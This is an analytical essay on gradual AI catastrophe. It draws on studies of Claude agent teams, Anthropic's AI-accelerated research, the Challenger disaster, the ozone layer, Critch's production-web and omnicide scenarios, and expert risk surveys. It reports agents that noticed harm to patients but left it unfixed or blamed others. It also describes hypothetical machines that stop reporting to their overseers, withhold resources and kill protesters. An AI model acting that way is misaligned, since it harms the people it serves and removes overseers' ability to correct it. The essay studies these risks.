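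Researchers can test this more cleanly with AI agents, because they can give the same job to one copy of a model or to nine. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on five of Anthropic's Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams*. In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch 27 of them to reach 95%. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, even without false alarms. The agents therefore had to give up one of the two goals, and the researchers recorded which one they gave up.

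In the team version, a manager agent divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a coder agent. Each arrangement typically ran about thirty times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a lone agent's, so they missed another sixteen or seventeen of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore cannot predict a team's behavior from one agent's behavior or from a team's results on another task.

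Srinivasan and colleagues then had a model read the agents' transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. Teams tested the program and noticed harm less often than lone agents, and when they noticed harm they were less likely to fix it. Some agents said that the problem belonged to someone else, or explained it away. Across the five models, lone agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for these behaviours. What psychologists call diffusion of responsibility therefore seems to explain most of the gap in this task. This explanation worked much less well for news recommendations, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

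Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not reliably help either, apparently because no single coder was in charge of safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety document for everyone.

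These results come only from Claude models, on tasks where earlier research had already found a gap. Srinivasan and colleagues told the model that read the transcripts how each run had ended, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to quote evidence for each one. An agent that stays within its assigned part is often doing what its users want, and one that rewrote other people's code whenever it noticed a possible problem could also cause harm.

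The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each agent a different person to serve, which is closer to how an economy works. They built 77 scenarios in which people's requests competed for something limited, and compared a single agent serving everyone with separate agents that could message one another. The results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings were as follows:

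| What people shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Machines for testing software before a deadline | Value of released work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

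The fourth setting involved group meals and trips where one person had a particular request. A single agent honoured that request about twice as often as separate agents did. It also did better when the request concerned someone's safety, such as eating early because of medication.

As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four separate agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, information about some urgent patients arrived in pieces over several calls. When Opus 5's teams failed to book such a patient in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message had often not entered its working context before it ordered. The clinic and booking teams had the information they needed but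 did not use it, which also happens in human offices.

The remedies varied with the setting. Having a lead agent helped teams divide the computing budget, but giving a lead sole control over placing group orders did little. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages worked far better. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the success rate of Opus 5's teams to 95%, above the single agent's 84%, so dividing the work does not have to make the result worse.

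Paliskara and colleagues studied simulations. They scored the main outcomes mechanically, but used Claude models to judge whether agents had made things up or consented to one another's actions, and did not check the models against human judges. Some of the gap probably reflects conflicting aims and bad timing, which are different from diffusion of responsibility. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported both this work and the study by Srinivasan and colleagues, and neither shows how often human organisations fail in these ways. Applying the remedies is a harder problem. The experimenters could each appoint a lead, but no manager oversees all the world's companies and governments, and as Paliskara and colleagues point out, nobody may be in charge of a system that has grown up by itself.

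### How slow change comes to seem normal

Even someone with the authority to act has to notice that something is wrong. In *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and researcher at University College London, distinguishes "sexy" risks, which attract money and airtime, from "unsexy" ones, which people neglect, play down or describe as something else. She argues that unsexy risks are complex and develop gradually, and that weaknesses in how people think make such risks easy to overlook. Her leading example, overpopulation, is debatable because birth rates have fallen in most of the world, but her point about attention could hold even if she is wrong about population. Neglected risks are not necessarily the worst ones, since some dangers get little attention because they are small.

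The political scientists Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard describe similar problems as "creeping crises" in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2020). A creeping crisis threatens something that a society values or needs to live. It develops over time and across borders, and smaller events give early signs of it. Authorities pay attention now and then but never deal with it fully. It has no clear starting day that forces a government to convene its ministers, unlike an earthquake or a bank failure. On this account, people can know about a danger for decades without ever treating it as an emergency.

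Some direct evidence suggests that people's idea of normal shifts quickly. Frances Moore and colleagues compared over two billion social media posts with local weather records from across the United States, and reported in 2019 that people stopped remarking on unusual temperatures after a few years of them. People judged temperatures against roughly the previous two to eight years. But the posts suggested that extreme temperatures made people just as unhappy after they had stopped remarking on them. Someone who compares each year only with the last few may never find a year alarming, however much the temperature rises over their lifetime.

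Specialists whose job is to notice danger can get used to it too. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger with O-ring seals that its engineers knew were imperfect. The O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets and were not supposed to be damaged by hot gas. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found an eroded ring. They studied it and concluded that the safety margin was large enough to keep flying. They did the same when more rings came back damaged, and they came to expect damage that the design had not allowed for.

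On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. Diane Vaughan calls the gradual acceptance of warning signs over the preceding years the "normalization of deviance". She found that the people involved had mostly followed their organisations' rules, and she rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Divided responsibility also contributed, because reports became shorter and more reassuring as they passed up the hierarchy.

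The data that might have stopped the Challenger launch already existed. People who looked only at flights with damaged seals could see no clear connection between damage and temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the flights. It found damage on three of the twenty flights whose joints had been at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, and on all four whose joints had been at 63°F (17°C) or colder.

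Vaughan wrote with hindsight, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were in 1985. Engineers accept minor anomalies all the time, and a space agency that grounded its fleet over each one would never fly. NASA did redesign the joints after the accident, but in 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue.

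### AI companies speeding up AI research

All these causes appear in AI companies' current decision to have AI do more and more of the research that produces better AI. If this makes progress much faster, people will have less time to find out whether each new system is safe. It might still turn out well, so this case can show why a risky activity continues, but not that it will end in catastrophe. Anthropic itself regards the danger as serious. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, it said that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

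Much of the work is routine. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's leaders say Claude writes over 90% of the company's code, counting scripts and experiments. That share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. One employee had written no code for about five months. Developers were producing eight times as much code as before they had such agents, although Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

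METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining the acceleration of AI research and development at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

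Some researchers doubt that AI deserves so much of the credit. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed that year. That happened when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and coding agents were too weak at the time to explain it. Anthropic may simply have made the same change a year later. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done will also buy more computing power for their experiments. In one model he uses, progress is proportional to

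(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

Doubling labour alone then raises progress by about 46%, and only doubling both inputs doubles it. Once Tadepalli allows for the extra computing power, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speed-up, but his main concern is computing power for experiments.

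Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls a voluntary framework, set a threshold in advance for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. The company meets it if it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered more than two plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had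 already crossed the threshold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's share filing and shows how the company's position changed. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened to it, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said that it had met the threshold, a judgment based "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. Four days earlier, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had concluded from METR's report that the company was already past the threshold.

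Anthropic's leaders knowingly chose to keep automating research. They had named the danger, defined a limit and told investors that people might lose sight of some of what the company's systems were doing. Their choice also fits Critch's account of competition. In September, chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its research. Zinner quotes the safety policy on its more demanding industry-wide recommendations: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Publishing a lower figure in August than the private report made plausible was also a knowing decision, as were the redactions.

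By contrast, an engineer who accepts a page of code from Claude, or a team that runs another batch of experiments overnight, is making a routine decision. These people presumably know that the company as a whole is speeding up, but each choice adds almost nothing to that, and refusing would mainly make them worse at their jobs. If AI's help causes most of the acceleration, it comes from thousands of these choices. If Tadepalli is right that computing power matters more, a larger part comes from a few big purchases that executives approve deliberately, and a regulator could find and restrict those purchases more easily.

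It is harder to tell whether Anthropic is getting used to a danger as NASA did. A written threshold and an outside evaluator with access to internal data are good protection against this, and NASA might have benefited from both. Anthropic also announced that it had reached its threshold, although Zinner found the announcement only in the filing, not on the company's news or policy pages. But a threshold set in advance protects people only if reaching it leads to an important change. Anthropic plans to keep detailed records of important development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by people and machines, and test its models' alignment systematically. These measures could make the research safer, but none of them slows it down.

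### How people saved the ozone layer

People sometimes notice slow harms and stop them, as they did with damage to the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons were useful, legal chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans. Nobody who made or bought them meant any harm, and each can did almost no damage. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chemicals would destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe losses over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Countries have stopped using nearly all the chemicals the treaty controls, and a United Nations panel concluded in 2022 that most of the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

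Competition, divided responsibility and creeping normality do not seem to make disaster inevitable, since all three were present when countries acted to protect the ozone layer. Chemical companies competed, no office was responsible for the stratosphere, and nobody could see the damage. Countries have also stopped putting lead in petrol for cars, although the last did so only in 2021, almost a century after doctors began warning about it.

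Several circumstances made it easier to protect the ozone layer. A small number of companies made most of the harmful chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries outside it, which addressed the problem of competition from them. From 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' costs of complying. The treaty also assigned particular people to review the science and tighten the limits, so somebody was responsible for the combined effect. The British scientists had measured ozone at the same Antarctic station since the 1950s, which gave them a fixed baseline for judging the low values they later recorded. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software flagged them as possible errors because they were far lower than expected.

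These advantages carry over only in part.

| What helped with ozone | Carbon dioxide | Faster AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Billions of people and companies emit it | A handful of companies lead |
| Profitable substitutes | Good ones for electricity and cars, weaker ones for cement and aviation | Slower research gives a company no comparable advantage |
| Public measurements over decades | Continuous since 1958 | Companies hold most of the evidence |
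| A harm that voters feared for themselves | Heat, floods and fires, often blamed on other causes | Mostly predictions so far |

AI research looks easier to control than carbon dioxide in one respect, because governments would have to bind far fewer companies, but it looks harder in most others. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, so its owner lost very little by giving up chlorofluorocarbons, whereas an AI company that slowed its research would give up what it thinks will keep it ahead of its rivals. The danger is also less well documented than ozone depletion was. Anyone could read the Antarctic measurements, while much of METR's evidence remains confidential, and benchmarks become less informative as models approach perfect scores.

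Luck also helped to limit the damage to the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that industry could have used bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, so the world would have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it. In fact, the damage was still reversible when the treaty was agreed, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's warning. At twice its earlier pace, AI research would make thirteen years of progress in six and a half, and Anthropic has already recognised at least one acceleration only after it had happened.

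## Automated companies that no longer need people

A company that depends on living customers and workers has at least some reason to leave them a habitable world. The companies that made chlorofluorocarbons, for example, sold them to people who could get skin cancer, vote, and buy something else. Critch has described how companies could stop depending on people. His best-known story about this, the "production web", appeared in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The story of unintended omnicide that he and Tsimerman published in 2025 ends in much the same way.

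### The production web

In the story, technology companies sell a "management assistant" that studies a company's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also supervise their staff directly and settle disputes, so it takes over most of their work, and sometimes the chief executive's. No company has to buy it, but those that decide slowly lose business to faster ones, and soon nearly every industry uses it.

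The most automated companies then trade more and more with one another, because they answer faster and negotiate more inventively. Critch mentions materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything. Together, these industries can supply a factory with a site, raw materials, power, and machines that make other machines, so they can run without any outside company. An engineering version of the software improves the management software, and within a few years most of these companies have retired their human workers on generous terms.

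Up to this point nearly everyone gains, which is partly why regulation fails. The companies have switched from banks to digital currencies, so auditors can learn little about their activities. Courts can't help much either, because American antitrust law mostly judges companies by whether consumers suffer, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests how people could lose this ability. Experts learn to check work by first doing its routine parts, so a company that automates its junior jobs also stops training the people who would later check its work. Without shared ways to verify machines' work and without proper pricing of liability, the paper predicts a "Hollow Economy", in which measured activity booms while human control declines.

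By the time people agree that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, it is too late to stop the companies. Their facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep people content, so they do less and less for them. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run out, and humanity goes extinct while the machines keep running.

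### What changes between the versions

Critch wrote four versions of the story, which differ in who does what and when.

| Version | What companies automate first | Why banks and governments fall behind | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' decisions | Companies abandon banks, and auditors lose the trail | Years |
| Engineering first | Writing software | As above | Years |
| Banks adapt | Managers' decisions | Banks automate too, and countries compete to have the loosest rules | Years |
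| Flash economy | Bargaining and deal-making | The public is delighted, so governments hesitate | One to two years until people lose control |

The order in which jobs disappear doesn't change the ending, because a company gains by automating whichever part of its work is still slow. The ending is also the same whether new currencies replace the banks or the banks automate themselves. In the third version, regulators sensibly demand regular reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Countries that demand less attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries must relax their rules or lose importance. By the time citizens call for a shutdown, their governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

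In the flash economy, a company promotes its new currency by giving away bargaining software. Other people use the software to create organisations that run on code instead of staff. Five exist after a month, and within five months they have deals with almost every major company. One of them gives away houses, starting at 10,000 a day. Later, three of them cover the Earth with factories, each of which builds five more factories a day. At that rate, and with enough materials, one factory would lead to nearly ten million on the tenth day, even if each lasted only a day.

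This fast version is the least convincing example of ordinary decisions adding up, because armed drones visit heads of state to coerce them into giving up their nuclear weapons. In the management-first version, nobody does anything that would look like a crime until very late.

Critch uses the versions to show what he means by a robust agent-agnostic process, and they do that well. But he chose where each story would end, so their common ending is not evidence that real competition is so robust. He did not write a version in which, say, the large economies agree on a tax and enforce it, although he said he thought the problems could be solved.

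### The story of unintended omnicide

Critch and Tsimerman put dates on the early steps of their story, so it is possible to compare them with events.

| Date in the story | What happens | The position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Language models handle business correspondence as standard in many sectors, and customers object to dealing with a person | Businesses commonly use the models, but the change in customers' preferences is doubtful |
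| 2027 | Humanoid robots become common, at perhaps 2% of the figures on big-city streets | No city is close to this |
| 2028–2029 | People debate whether robots are sentient, and some places grant them rights | The debate has begun, mostly about software |
| 2030 | Robots join the workforce as legal persons | Lawyers are discussing legal forms for AI agents |

The first step is about half right. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but in 2025 it began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The robots seem to be arriving later than predicted. In a city of eight million, 2% would be about 160,000 robots, if they went out as often as people do.

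Some of the story's political steps have arguably begun early, at least symbolically. In the story, politicians promise to rubber-stamp the advice of AI systems, which later run for office themselves. In September 2025, Albania appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement, though the prime minister remained responsible for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", a legal form for companies that AI systems would run and people would own. The paper considers the objection that A-corps would hasten disempowerment, and replies that AI will become more important to the economy anyway, that governments can redistribute income, and that people will still be able to vote and regulate. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, by contrast, the robots own themselves and people become a minority of the electorate. Idaho and Utah, however, have passed statutes against legal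 personhood for AI.

The dates are a weak test of the scenario, because a world where software answers the mail could lead to almost any outcome, and the steps that kill people come after 2030. In the scenario, robots with legal rights pledge their wages to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. They do nearly all the work and also become the main customers. A few people still matter economically because they own machines in places that allow it. Elsewhere, farming earns less than solar panels, and factories release pollution that harms only living things. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years of the world giving up agriculture.

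### Killing protesters "as pests"

Critch and Tsimerman introduce this as a story in which nobody has the goal of killing humans. Near the end, however, some people try to regain control by force, and the machines kill them "as pests". Those killings could make the whole omnicide intentional under Critch and Tsimerman's own rule of transferred intent.

Under this classification, whether the omnicide is intentional depends on whether the killings cause the famine. If people would have starved even without the revolt, they don't. But if the revolt was humanity's last chance to get the farmland back, killing the rebels removed the one thing that might have saved everyone else, and the omnicide seems intentional. The first interpretation fits the story better, since the rebels are outnumbered and badly outmatched. Even so, the claim that nobody has the goal of killing is false when the machines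 kill the rebels, unless machines don't count as anybody, which would be odd because they are legal persons in the story.

It's also unclear how to categorize an intentional version. AI politicians hold office in some countries by this time, so if one of their governments had sent the machines, the culprit would be a state rather than an AI system.

The story would work without any killing, because machines that only kept protesters off the land would cause the same famine. Even in the story as written, the omnicide is unintended in the stricter sense, just as a farmer who poisons the rats in a barn is not trying to make rats extinct.

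### When profit stops protecting people

Both stories depend on companies no longer needing people. While a company needs customers, workers or permission to operate, starvation harms its business. Once machines can replace the customers and workers, and nobody can withdraw the permission, that harm disappears, and land and water go to whoever pays most for them.

Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds ten people, who together can pay up to $3,000 a year to rent it. A company that wants the land for solar panels offers $2,000, so the land keeps growing food. Years later, the machine economy has grown and the company offers $20,000. To match that, each of the ten would have to pay $2,000 a year for land alone. Someone who inherited shares in the company could easily pay that, but a former clerk with no savings couldn't, even though the world as a whole is far richer.

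Machines would have to use an enormous amount of power before they needed all the farmland. Solar farms produce very roughly 100 gigawatt-hours a year per square kilometre, and the world has about 15 million square kilometres of cropland. Covering all of it would produce around fifty times the electricity the world generated in 2024, and deserts would often be cheaper to cover first. Electricity use would take over a century to grow fifty-fold if it doubled every twenty years, but less than six years if it doubled every year. The famine would therefore require either explosive growth in electricity use or a very long time.

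The economics paper *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that still need human customers but replace workers with AI, even though the workers' wages pay for what the industry sells. Each company keeps everything it saves on wages, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales. In an invented example, each of ten companies can save $10 million by automating, but doing so costs the industry $30 million in sales, or $3 million per company. Each company therefore gains $7 million by automating, but if all ten do it, each ends up $20 million worse off. A single company that owned the whole industry would hold back. In the paper's extreme case, where every task is equally easy to automate, all the companies dismiss all their workers, although they would all earn more if they all held back.

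That traps the owners as well as the workers, so the owners have a reason to want a government to stop it. In Critch's story they don't have this reason, because other machines replace the lost customers and sales never fall.

Being useful can also protect people from a machine that has no goodwill towards them. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a greedy superintelligence would often stop short of taking everything. If several such systems competed, people could flee from the worst. A single system in control of everyone would gain more by taking a share of what people produce each year than by ruining them, as a secure king gains more from taxes than from plunder. A system with no long-term interest in people would still have to trade with them, since they could withhold what they had not yet produced. Thompson admits that people do worse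 in each successive case. All three protections also require people to produce something the machine wants, and the stories describe what happens when they don't.

Whether people would become so useless is uncertain. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how people and copies of AI systems form companies. In the model, copies that cooperate very well can dominate a large market even if each is only modestly skilled. In one case, the number of employed specialists falls from twelve to zero. In others, human companies survive in small niche markets. People can also remain worth hiring alongside more capable machines if their wages are low enough relative to the cost of computing power. But those wages must at least match what people could get by other means, and in practice they must also be enough to buy food. If competition from machines has raised the price of land, the wage at which a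 person is worth hiring may be too low to live on.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, responded to the production web scenario by asking why any company would behave this way. He argued that if the software running a company does what its owners want, the company can automate completely, trade with other machines and grow as fast as any rival, and its owners will still receive the proceeds. Owners who were running short of food or air would tell the software to secure some. The scenario therefore requires the machines, at some point, to withhold resources from the people they are supposed to serve, which Christiano considers ordinary misalignment that has little to do with competition.

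Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control of its company. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to stop holding them, perhaps after it has warned them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to keep holding the meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. Critch also said that alignment comes in degrees and that almost perfect alignment may not be good enough, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

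Christiano disagreed that such a system was close to aligned. He saw a machine that keeps its owners happy with each decision, while moving further from what they really want, as a central example of the failure alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

Critch's other argument was that companies with no purpose except growth tend to outcompete those that also care about something else, such as people's relationships with their children. Christiano asked how big this advantage could be. Suppose that investors on average reinvest 99% of their income, and one who cares more about present-day people reinvests 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that investor's share of it will have fallen by about half. If both earn the same return, the loss is even smaller, because the share is multiplied by

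10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69,

a fall of about a third. The investor who spends more is still thousands of times richer than at the start. Taxes, Christiano added, usually move far more than this from people who save to people who spend. He thought competition more likely to do harm through war, or through a scramble for space in which property rights were insecure.

Critch replied that small advantages accumulate. A business culture devoted to efficiency could develop in one country too gradually to alarm its leaders, and rival countries would then copy it to keep up. He thought it would be easy for machines in different countries to cooperate on production but hard for them to cooperate on protecting human values, which are harder to specify. Christiano asked for a concrete example of why American and Chinese manufacturers of the same product would cooperate better than the two countries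 do, when a company that gave away its know-how would lose to one that sold it. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. The exchange ended with Critch saying he would try to collect the main confusions in a new post.

Christiano had the stronger argument about growth, because Critch never showed why companies that care only about growth would gain enough to push everyone else out, unless their machines had already escaped their owners' control. But they agreed more than they seemed to about whether the story could happen. Christiano granted that people would be reasonably happy with such systems for many purposes, and that commercial pressure might therefore not make them safe. They still disagreed, mainly about the remedy. Christiano wanted more research on making each system do what its owner wants, and Critch wanted more on helping companies and countries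 reach agreements.

Christiano's objection also applies only to people who own something. A perfectly obedient company owes nothing to a clerk without savings, who has to rely on charity, taxes or the law. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, argued that governments would step in. A few large states have most of the world's economic and military power, and they have regulated companies and invaded countries over much smaller matters. He thought that if honest AI advisers told these states that everyone was about to die, including their leaders, the states would be few enough to strike a bargain and strong enough to carry it out. He said the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought it unlikely. The shared-need argument works best in cases like this, with few actors and a known threshold.

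### Industrial dehumanization

In October 2024 Critch published a much more pessimistic forecast, which covered two routes to extinction. In the first, people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. In the second, which he called "industrial dehumanization", people keep control of the first AGI systems but then automate one industry after another, until the automated industries can sustain an economy without humans. Pollution, exhausted resources or armed conflict then kill everyone.

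| Outcome | Probability | Most likely period in which it is decided | When the last people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of early AGI | 35% | Before 2030 (28 of the 35 points) | Before 2040, if decided by 2030 |
| Industrial dehumanization | A further 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40 of the 50 points) | 2040 to 2050 |
| Survival | 15% | | |

Critch put the total chance of human extinction by 2050 at 85%, but asked readers to treat this as a forecast to change, not as fate. He gave humanity a 65% chance of keeping control of the first AGI systems, and his figures imply a 77% chance (50 out of 65) of extinction even if it does. Davidson, by contrast, guessed that people are far less likely to lose power to aligned AI than to misaligned AI or a small group of humans.

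Critch's estimates in 2021 were also much less specific. He gave a chance of at least 10% that humanity would go extinct this century because two or more cultures raced to give up control of their technology, and a chance of at most about 3% that a single system would take over. The first figure was only a lower limit, so we can't tell exactly how much his estimate later rose.

In the 2024 forecast, Critch also gives a different answer to Christiano. Machines may obey their owners perfectly, but some owners don't mind if humanity ends, an attitude he calls "successionism". He expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the change and to grow more powerful as it proceeds, until machines replace them too. Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already feel this way. This estimate is his impression rather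 than a survey result, and saying that humanity deserves to be replaced is very different from acting on that view.

This answer avoids the problem of misalignment, but it makes the catastrophe less clearly unintended. Someone who wants machines to replace humanity is aiming at extinction, not just accepting it as a consequence of progress. If such people supplied most of the pressure, industrial dehumanization would be partly deliberate, and routine business decisions would explain less of it.

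### A faster catastrophe first

One reader of the forecast doubted that industrial dehumanization would have time to kill anyone, because machines able to run a whole economy without people could presumably also design weapons that were hard to defend against. Even if every system obeyed its owner, the reader argued, somebody would use such a weapon or release one by accident well before the farmland ran out. Critch agreed that any extinction completed within about ten years would probably come from loss of control. His 50% estimate was for a slower process ending in the 2040s, assuming no loss of control happened first.

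This reply keeps the two probabilities from overlapping, but it gives no reason why people would survive the dangerous weapons for so long. How much that matters depends on the yearly risk. If a society took fifteen years to die out through automation and had a 5% chance each year of dying suddenly instead, the slow process would have about a 46% chance of finishing. At 20% a year, the chance would be less than 4%. Critch's figures also add up to 100%, so they leave no probability for an engineered pandemic that kills everyone while AI remains under control, unless he counts it as part of industrial dehumanization.

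The objection is therefore a good reason to lower the 50%, but not to dismiss the slow route, because nobody knows the yearly risk and advanced technology could also improve defences. Jedlička makes the related criticism that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people slowly lose influence. A war or a severe crash could stop the machine economy from forming. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the fast and slow routes can reinforce each other. Institutions that depend on AI may protect people less well against a sudden disaster, and a disaster may push the survivors to hand over more control.

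### What experts have estimated

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, conducted in August 2020, before Critch published the production web, gave little support to any one story. It asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. Seventy-five replied. The median estimates for the five were all between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" got 20%. The scenario closest to Critch's story was one in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. The respondents disagreed widely, and their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

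*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 other researchers asked AI scientists for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question covered all routes to these outcomes, both fast and slow.

More recent estimates vary even more. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment with Kulveit, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, which need not involve extinction. He also imagined people coming to see the upkeep of "legacy" humans as irresponsible, because the same resources could simulate millions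 of more sympathetic beings. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. Most of them work on such risks, so they probably already thought the danger was serious.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three of 24 AI risks that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%). Critch expects industrial dehumanization to be decided mostly after 2030, so these answers are barely relevant to it.

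*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026 on a longer-term question: how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progresses slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progresses rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Critch's 85% chance of extinction by 2050 is seventeen times the panel's figure for rapid progress, even though extinction is far worse than the outcome the panel considered. Most of this gap reflects real disagreement, because a decline fast enough to kill everyone by 2050 would easily have met the panel's definition. The five-year limit in that definition could explain part of the gap. A famine that killed 9% of the population every five years would never count, yet after fifty years, ignoring births, it would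 have killed 61% of the people alive at the start.

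## The gradual loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture

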